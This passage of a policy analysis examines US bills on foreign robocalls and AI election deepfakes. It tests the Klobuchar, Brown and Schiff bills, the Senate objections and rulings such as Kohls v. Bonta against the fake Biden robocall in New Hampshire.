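In the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairmen Guthrie and Hudson Announce C&T Subcommittee Markup of Six Bills* (2026), Guthrie and Hudson gave no reason for leaving the bill out. The committee's Democrats gave none either on their page for the meeting, *Markup of 6 Bills, Subcommittee on Communications and Technology* (2026). The timing of Rupy's criticism is not enough to show that it decided the matter, though it is an obvious possible reason. Having a Democratic lead sponsor can't be the whole explanation, because the AI for Secure Networks Act also pairs a Democrat, Robert Menendez, with a Republican, and it advanced.

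On 16 September the full committee approved five of the six bills, each by a unanimous roll-call vote (Neenan, 2026, *House Commerce Committee Clears Five Telecom Bills*). It did not consider the sixth, which concerned foreign-made robots. The five therefore included the Foreign Robocall Elimination Act but not the QUIET Act.

### Why the Foreign Robocall Elimination Act is different

The QUIET Act would regulate what callers say and how much the government can fine them. The Foreign Robocall Elimination Act deals with the companies that let illegal calls onto the network, without changing the rules for callers. Addison McDowell, a North Carolina Republican, and Kelly Morrison, a Minnesota Democrat, lead that bill in the House.

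The bill would set up a task force of federal officials and seven private-sector members to recommend how to stop illegal calls from abroad. It would also strengthen the industry group that traces illegal calls. The group would need to renew its official status every three years instead of every year, according to the Office of Rep. Addison McDowell's *McDowell’s Bipartisan Foreign Robocall Elimination Act Advances Through House Subcommittee* (2026). USTelecom, the trade association that set up the group, welcomed the bill.

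The House bill's most direct measure would let the FCC require a phone company to post a bond of up to $100,000 before it registers in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, if the FCC decides this is necessary to protect the database. The Senate version would require a $100,000 bond, according to the Congressional Research Service. Phone companies must certify their anti-robocall measures in the database, and other companies must refuse calls from any company the FCC removes. The FCC barred more than 1,200 companies in August 2025 alone.

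The bond would avoid one weakness of the QUIET Act by giving the government a claim on some money before anything went wrong. Supporters also expect insurers to check the companies they cover. The Congressional Research Service's main concern is that the cost could burden small companies that have done nothing wrong. McDowell's text directs the FCC to exempt established companies, which is meant to address this concern. But the $100,000 bond is small compared with the fines in robocall cases, and only a tenth of what Lingo agreed to pay.

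The task force could take almost 21 months to report. The text that McDowell offered in June as an amendment to another bill would give the FCC 270 days to set it up and the task force another 360 days to report. The task force would have to estimate how many illegal calls come from abroad, a sensible question given how much the FTC's view differs from the industry's tracing data. It would also have to examine how the Justice Department pursues unpaid fines.

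The FCC Legal Enforcement Act, S. 2095 in the 118th Congress, addressed unpaid fines more directly. It would have let the FCC go to court itself if the Justice Department did not sue within a set period, which might have mattered for Kramer's $6 million fine. The Foreign Robocall Elimination Act would have done little about his call, which did not come from abroad.

The FCC can already take some action against robocalls without Congress. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reported that the FCC voted on 19 November 2026 to bar several Chinese telecom companies from direct access to US phone numbers, partly to prevent scam robocalls.

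### What happens in January 2027

The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then expires, even if a committee has approved it. The Foreign Robocall Elimination Act has the best chance of becoming law in time. The U.S. Senate's *Foreign Robocall Elimination Act* (2026) has been on that chamber's calendar since June, so both chambers have a version ready for a floor vote, but they would still have to pass the same text.

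The other way to pass a robocall bill is to attach it to a bill that Congress has to pass. McDowell tried this in June by filing an amendment to the annual defense bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). Filing an amendment does not guarantee a vote, and in September he was still taking his bill through committee separately. The amendment contained neither the AI notice nor the higher penalties for AI impersonation, so even if Congress adopted it, Sorensen, Curtis and Allen would have to find sponsors and start again in the new Congress.

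## What would the election-deepfake bills have done, and why did the Senate not pass them?

One of the two main Senate bills would have banned deceptive AI media of federal candidates, and the other would have required a notice on political ads made largely with AI. Both would probably have covered the New Hampshire call. In July 2024 Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat who sponsored them, tried to pass them by unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, objected to both.

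### The ban on deceptive AI media

Josh Hawley of Missouri was Klobuchar's lead Republican partner on S. 2770, the *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2024). The bill would have added a section to FECA, the campaign finance law, banning anyone from knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" AI-generated audio, images or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money.

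Media counts as deceptive only if AI generated or altered it so that it appears authentic. A reasonable person, considering where it appeared, would also have to either get a "fundamentally different" impression than the unaltered original would give, or believe that someone said or did something they did not.

The bill exempted satire and parody without requiring a label, but defined neither term. Broadcasters could show a deepfake in genuine news coverage if they made clear that its authenticity was in question. Newspapers and online publications could carry one if they stated that it did not accurately represent the candidate.

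A candidate could have sued for a court order against distribution, damages and legal fees, but would have needed "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The original bill would also have made any violation defamation per se, which generally means the plaintiff does not have to prove harm. The Senate Rules Committee removed that clause.

Kramer's call fits the ban well. AI generated the voice, it sounded like Biden, and Kramer knew it was fake. Biden was a candidate for federal office even though his name was not on the New Hampshire ballot, and FECA's definition of an election includes primaries held only to express a preference among presidential candidates. Kramer's lawyers argued to the state jury that the primary was a straw poll and that Biden was not a declared candidate, but those arguments would have been much weaker under the ban. Kramer's claim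 that he meant to warn people about AI is hard to reconcile with a message telling Democrats to save their votes.

The remedy would have done less. Only candidates could have sued, not the voters who got the call or Kathy Sullivan, whose number it displayed. A court order would have come too late to stop calls that went out in a single day. Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate, so he might have struggled to show that they harmed him.

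### The disclaimer bill

Klobuchar sponsored S. 3875, the *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2024*, with Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican. It would have allowed AI in political ads but required a clear notice if AI had created or materially altered any image, audio or video in them. Minor edits such as cropping and colour correction would not have counted, as long as they left a reasonable person with essentially the same impression.

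The bill covers ads that urge people to vote for or against a candidate or that ask for campaign money. It also covers any ad that refers to a candidate and runs between 120 days before a primary and the general election. Using a candidate's voice counts as referring to them.

The bill had no exception for satire and would have applied even to ads that were not deceptive. The Mercury News' *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) described an ad in the California governor's race in which Gavin Newsom operates a robotic machine that picks his successor. Nobody could mistake that for real footage, but the bill would have required a notice on it if the race had been federal.

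The New Hampshire call would have needed a notice too, because the bill covers phone banks, which FECA defines as more than 500 similar calls within 30 days. For audio, the model notice lasts at least four seconds, comes at the beginning or end, and names whoever paid.

Kramer's fine for leaving out the notice could have been small. The bill would have let the FEC impose up to $50,000 "per covered communication" and required it to consider how widely the communication was distributed. That suggests that a message sent to thousands of people counts as one communication. On this reading, the maximum would have been less than one percent of his FCC fine.

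One procedural rule would have suited Kramer's case, though, because he never gave the FCC a substantive reply. Under that rule, if someone failed to answer the FEC's notice of a complaint in time, the FEC would treat the failure as an admission of the facts.

### The election-office bill and the House bills

Klobuchar's third bill, S. 3897, was the *Preparing Election Administrators for AI Act* (2024), which she sponsored with Susan Collins, a Maine Republican. It would have required the Election Assistance Commission, a federal agency that helps states run elections, to issue voluntary guidelines on AI within 60 days. The guidelines would have covered cybersecurity and how election offices should respond to false information made with AI. The committee added a study of AI in the 2024 elections. The bill would not have restricted anyone, so it would not have stopped Kramer, but the guidelines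 might have helped officials correct his message faster.

Other members proposed a variety of approaches, and none of their bills got past a committee referral.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Method | Last recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1596 / H.R. 3044 | Klobuchar / Clarke | Notice on ads with AI images or video | Referral, May 2023 |
| H.R. 4611 | Espaillat | Ban on malicious paid imitations of a candidate's voice | Referral, 13 July 2023 |
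| H.R. 8384 | Kilmer, Gonzales | House version of S. 2770 | Referral, 14 May 2024 |
| H.R. 8668 | Morelle | House version of S. 3875 | Referral, 7 June 2024 |
| H.R. 8858 | Brown | Ban on using AI to cheat people out of voting, plus AI notices | Referral, 27 June 2024 |
| H.R. 9639 | Schiff | Wider ban on posing as a candidate or party | Referral, 17 September 2024 |

Two of the older bills might not have covered the New Hampshire call. According to the summary in The Lobby's *REAL Political Advertisements Act* (2023), which does not mention audio, H.R. 3044 required its AI notice for images and video footage. Klobuchar's 2024 bill added audio, possibly partly because of the call, although S. 2770 had covered audio since 2023.

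Adriano Espaillat, a New York Democrat, wrote the *Candidate Voice Fraud Prohibition Act* (2023) specifically for cloned voices. It set a penalty of up to two years in prison, but only if the caller meant to injure the candidate's reputation or to deceive someone "into voting against the candidate". Kramer's message told Biden's supporters not to vote at all, so a prosecutor would have had to rely on the weak argument that it injured Biden's reputation.

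A bill from Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, came closer to addressing what was wrong with the call. The *Securing Elections From AI Deception Act* (2024) would have made it a crime to use AI to defraud people of their right to vote, including by deceiving them about voting procedures. It would have covered developers and users of AI systems, but its weakness was that it exempted individual users "acting in a non-commercial context". Kramer was a professional consultant but said he had acted on his own initiative, so he could have argued that the exemption covered him.

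The *AI Ads Act* (2024), from Adam Schiff, then a California congressman, took the simplest approach. It would extend FECA's misrepresentation ban from candidates and their agents to everyone, and would drop the condition that the misrepresentation concern a matter damaging to the person impersonated. The bill mentions AI, but the extension would also cover human impressionists. A call in a fake Biden voice is a clear case of posing as Biden, whoever pays for it, so it would no longer have mattered whether Kramer was working for the Phillips campaign.

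### The votes in committee and the objections on the floor

The Rules Committee approved Klobuchar's three bills on 15 May 2024. Roll Call's *Senate Rules advances three AI election bills* (2024) reported votes of 9–2 along party lines for both the ban and the disclaimer bill, and 11–0 for the election-office guidelines.

Fischer, the committee's senior Republican, said she too was worried about AI, but that the ban and the disclaimer bill were "over-inclusive" and reached beyond deepfakes. She also thought states should regulate their own elections. Feiner reported in *Senate committee passes three bills to safeguard elections from AI* that Fischer objected specifically to the ban because it would restrict unpaid political speech, which she said federal campaign finance law had never done in its 50 years.

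On 31 July, less than 100 days before the general election, Klobuchar asked the full Senate to pass the ban and the disclaimer bill by unanimous consent. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, spoke in support and cited the fake Biden robocalls (Congressional Record, 2024).

Fischer objected to the ban first. She called it overly broad, said it recycled parts of the For the People Act, a Democratic elections bill, and argued that its vague terms would "inevitably chill" protected speech. She gave less explanation for blocking the disclaimer bill, S. 3875. According to the Congressional Record, she compared it to two failed disclosure bills that she said had put new federal burdens on free speech. She did not name a provision she wanted changed.

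Klobuchar replied that Democratic and Republican lawyers had drafted the ban narrowly, and that Hawley would hardly support a radical bill. She defended the disclaimer bill by citing Supreme Court decisions that upheld disclosure rules. She said that eighteen states had passed laws on AI in elections and that eight of them, including Florida, required disclaimers. She asked whether anyone would claim that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, had signed an unconstitutional law. On states' rights, she said that her bills concerned only federal elections.

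Fischer's objections stopped the bills that day, but Schumer could still have scheduled an ordinary vote. Opponents could then have forced supporters to find 60 votes. The Democrats and their allies had 51, so they needed nine Republicans, and Hawley, Collins and Murkowski made only three. A contested bill also takes up days of floor time. Klobuchar hoped to reach an agreement with Fischer in the autumn, at least on disclaimers, but neither bill got a vote in the full Senate before the Congress ended.

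This doesn't explain why the Senate also failed to pass the election-office bill, which nobody on the committee had opposed. Klobuchar did not ask for unanimous consent to pass it on 31 July.

### How broad was the ban?

Fischer exaggerated when she said that the ban would prohibit ads containing AI-generated audio or visuals, including work done in common editing programs. The ban would not cover a brightened photograph or an honest animation, because neither would make a reasonable person believe in something that never happened.

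But she was right that the ban went beyond deepfakes of candidates. The text also covers deceptive AI media used "in carrying out a Federal election activity", which here means a public communication that promotes or attacks a federal candidate. An attack ad with a realistic AI scene of a riot could have violated the ban even if the scene showed no candidate.

The ban also has no spending threshold, so it would apply to a private person's social media post. It has no time limit either, even though its heading refers to media distributed "prior to election". According to Klobuchar, Minnesota's ban covers only the 90 days before an election.

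The bill's wording also supported Fischer's position, because it defines "deceptive" media but prohibits "materially deceptive" media without explaining what "materially" adds. The committee could have fixed these problems by narrowing the bill, as it had already done with the disclaimer bill, which it limited to ads that someone spent money on.

That change also weakened one of Klobuchar's examples. She told the Senate that her disclaimer bill would help with a parody video that Elon Musk had posted days earlier on X, the platform he owns. In the video, an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice spoke words she never said. The amended bill would have required a notice only if someone had paid to make or promote the video.

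### What the courts have said

The Congressional Research Service had predicted much of the legal dispute a year earlier, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Federal Election Campaigns* (2023). It said that a ban on AI campaign ads would face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that it is using the least restrictive means of achieving a compelling interest, and that courts would probably strike the ban down. *S. 2770, The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2024), a coalition letter organised by the technology think tank TechFreedom, made the same argument to the committee, calling the bill a "content-based prohibition of core political speech".

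Courts are more willing to uphold disclaimer requirements than limits on speech. In *McConnell v. FEC* (2003) and *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld rules requiring ads to state who was behind them, partly because such rules stop nobody from speaking. But courts may not consider it equally important for voters to know that an ad was made with AI. IssueVoter's *Should Congress Ban AI-Generated Misinformation in Federal Campaigns?* quotes Mitch McConnell, then the Senate's Republican leader, raising this difference. He said political disclaimers had only ever told voters who was paying for or endorsing an ad. A long notice could also burden the speaker by taking up too much of a short ad. Klobuchar was therefore too confident when she said that nobody could call her disclaimer bill unconstitutional.

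California soon provided a test when, in September 2024, it banned the distribution of materially deceptive election content, including deepfakes of candidates, in the months around an election. Christopher Kohls, who had made the Harris parody that Musk shared, sued. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, and in August 2025 he struck it down under the First Amendment. Mendez thought California had less restrictive options, such as answering false speech with more speech. He also objected to the label the law required on parody, which would have filled the screen of Kohls's video.

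This decision supports Fischer's position on the ban. S. 2770 would have avoided the problem with parody labels because it exempts parody completely, but the argument about less restrictive options also applies to it. One trial judge's decision does not bind courts elsewhere, so it suggests the ban would have been open to legal challenge but doesn't settle the question.

The same case's ruling on labels hurts the legal prospects of a disclaimer bill that requires a written notice throughout a video and makes no exception for satire. But in October 2024, Mendez left in place the part of California's law that required a spoken disclosure in audio-only messages, which include robocalls. A four-second notice is also a light burden.

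Minnesota's law, which Klobuchar had held up as a model, survived an early challenge. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block it because Kohls lacked standing to sue and another plaintiff, a state legislator, had waited too long. The judge did not rule that the ban was constitutional, so the decision helps Klobuchar's case less than it seems to.

Neither side said much about a narrower option with better legal prospects, which was to ban messages meant to mislead people about voting rules. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court wrote that it did not doubt that states may prohibit messages "intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures". The fake Biden call's suggestion that a primary vote would use up a November vote is such a message. Congress could ban these messages without deciding which unflattering videos of politicians are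 too deceptive to allow, and Brown's bill contained a similar ban.

### What the agencies did

The FEC had been considering AI since 2023, when the advocacy group Public Citizen asked it to apply FECA's misrepresentation ban to AI ads. The commissioners deadlocked that June on whether to invite comments, then agreed to do so in August.

On 19 September 2024, the Federal Election Commission declined to write a new regulation and instead issued an interpretive rule confirming that the existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation is "technology neutral" and so covers AI (Congressional Research Service, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy*, 2024). The rule was sensible but changed little, because the ban still applied only to candidates and their agents, and ads still needed no AI notice. Most commissioners appeared to believe they had no authority to go further without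 a new law.

In July 2024 the FCC proposed requiring radio and television stations to announce on air when a political ad contained AI-generated content, and to note this in their public files on political advertising. The rule would not have covered phone calls or ads on social media. Sean Cooksey, the FEC's Republican chairman, had already complained that the FCC was intruding on his agency's authority, while his Democratic vice chair, Ellen Weintraub, welcomed the FCC's help. In October a House member introduced the *Ending FCC Meddling in Our Elections Act* (2024) to block the rule.

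The FCC did not adopt the rule before the election. Adoption became unlikely after January 2025, when Brendan Carr, who had voted against proposing the rule, became the agency's chairman.

### The bills of 2025 and 2026

Klobuchar reintroduced the deepfake ban as S. 1213 on 31 March 2025, with Hawley, Collins and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, as co-sponsors (Axios, 2025). Julie Johnson, a Texas Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 5272 (2025), that September. The bill on guidelines for election offices returned in July 2025 as S. 2346, again with Collins's support.

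Joseph Morelle, a New York Democrat, revived the disclaimer bill on 23 July 2026, when he and four other Democrats introduced the *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* as H.R. 9922. Four days later Schiff, by then a senator, introduced S. 5135, a new *AI Ads Act* (2026) with the same provisions as his House bill. He worked on it with Representative Ro Khanna, also of California, and a House version, H.R. 9985, was introduced on 30 July. By then 30 states had similar laws, according to the news agency IANS in *US Lawmakers Propose Ban on Deceptive AI Campaign Ads* (2026).

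The new bill most relevant to the New Hampshire call is S. 4774, the *FAIR Elections Act of 2026*, which Jeff Merkley of Oregon and Alex Padilla of California introduced in June 2026. Padilla's office said in *Padilla, Merkley Seek New Election Safeguards Amid Growing Misuse of AI* that the bill would ban false AI-generated content meant to suppress votes, such as wrong information about when and where to vote. The bill would also restrict how states remove names from voter rolls, and all five of its original sponsors were Democrats. Combining the two subjects made Republicans less likely to support the AI ban, which might have attracted some of them on its own.

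The Senate has been more willing to act on other deepfakes, so the election bills seem to have stalled because they covered political speech. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill letting victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). In June its Judiciary Committee approved a bill that would make platforms remove unlicensed AI likenesses, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

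The last recorded action on each reintroduced election bill is its referral to committee. Any law Congress passed now would come too late for the November 2026 midterms, and the bills will expire in January along with those on robocalls.
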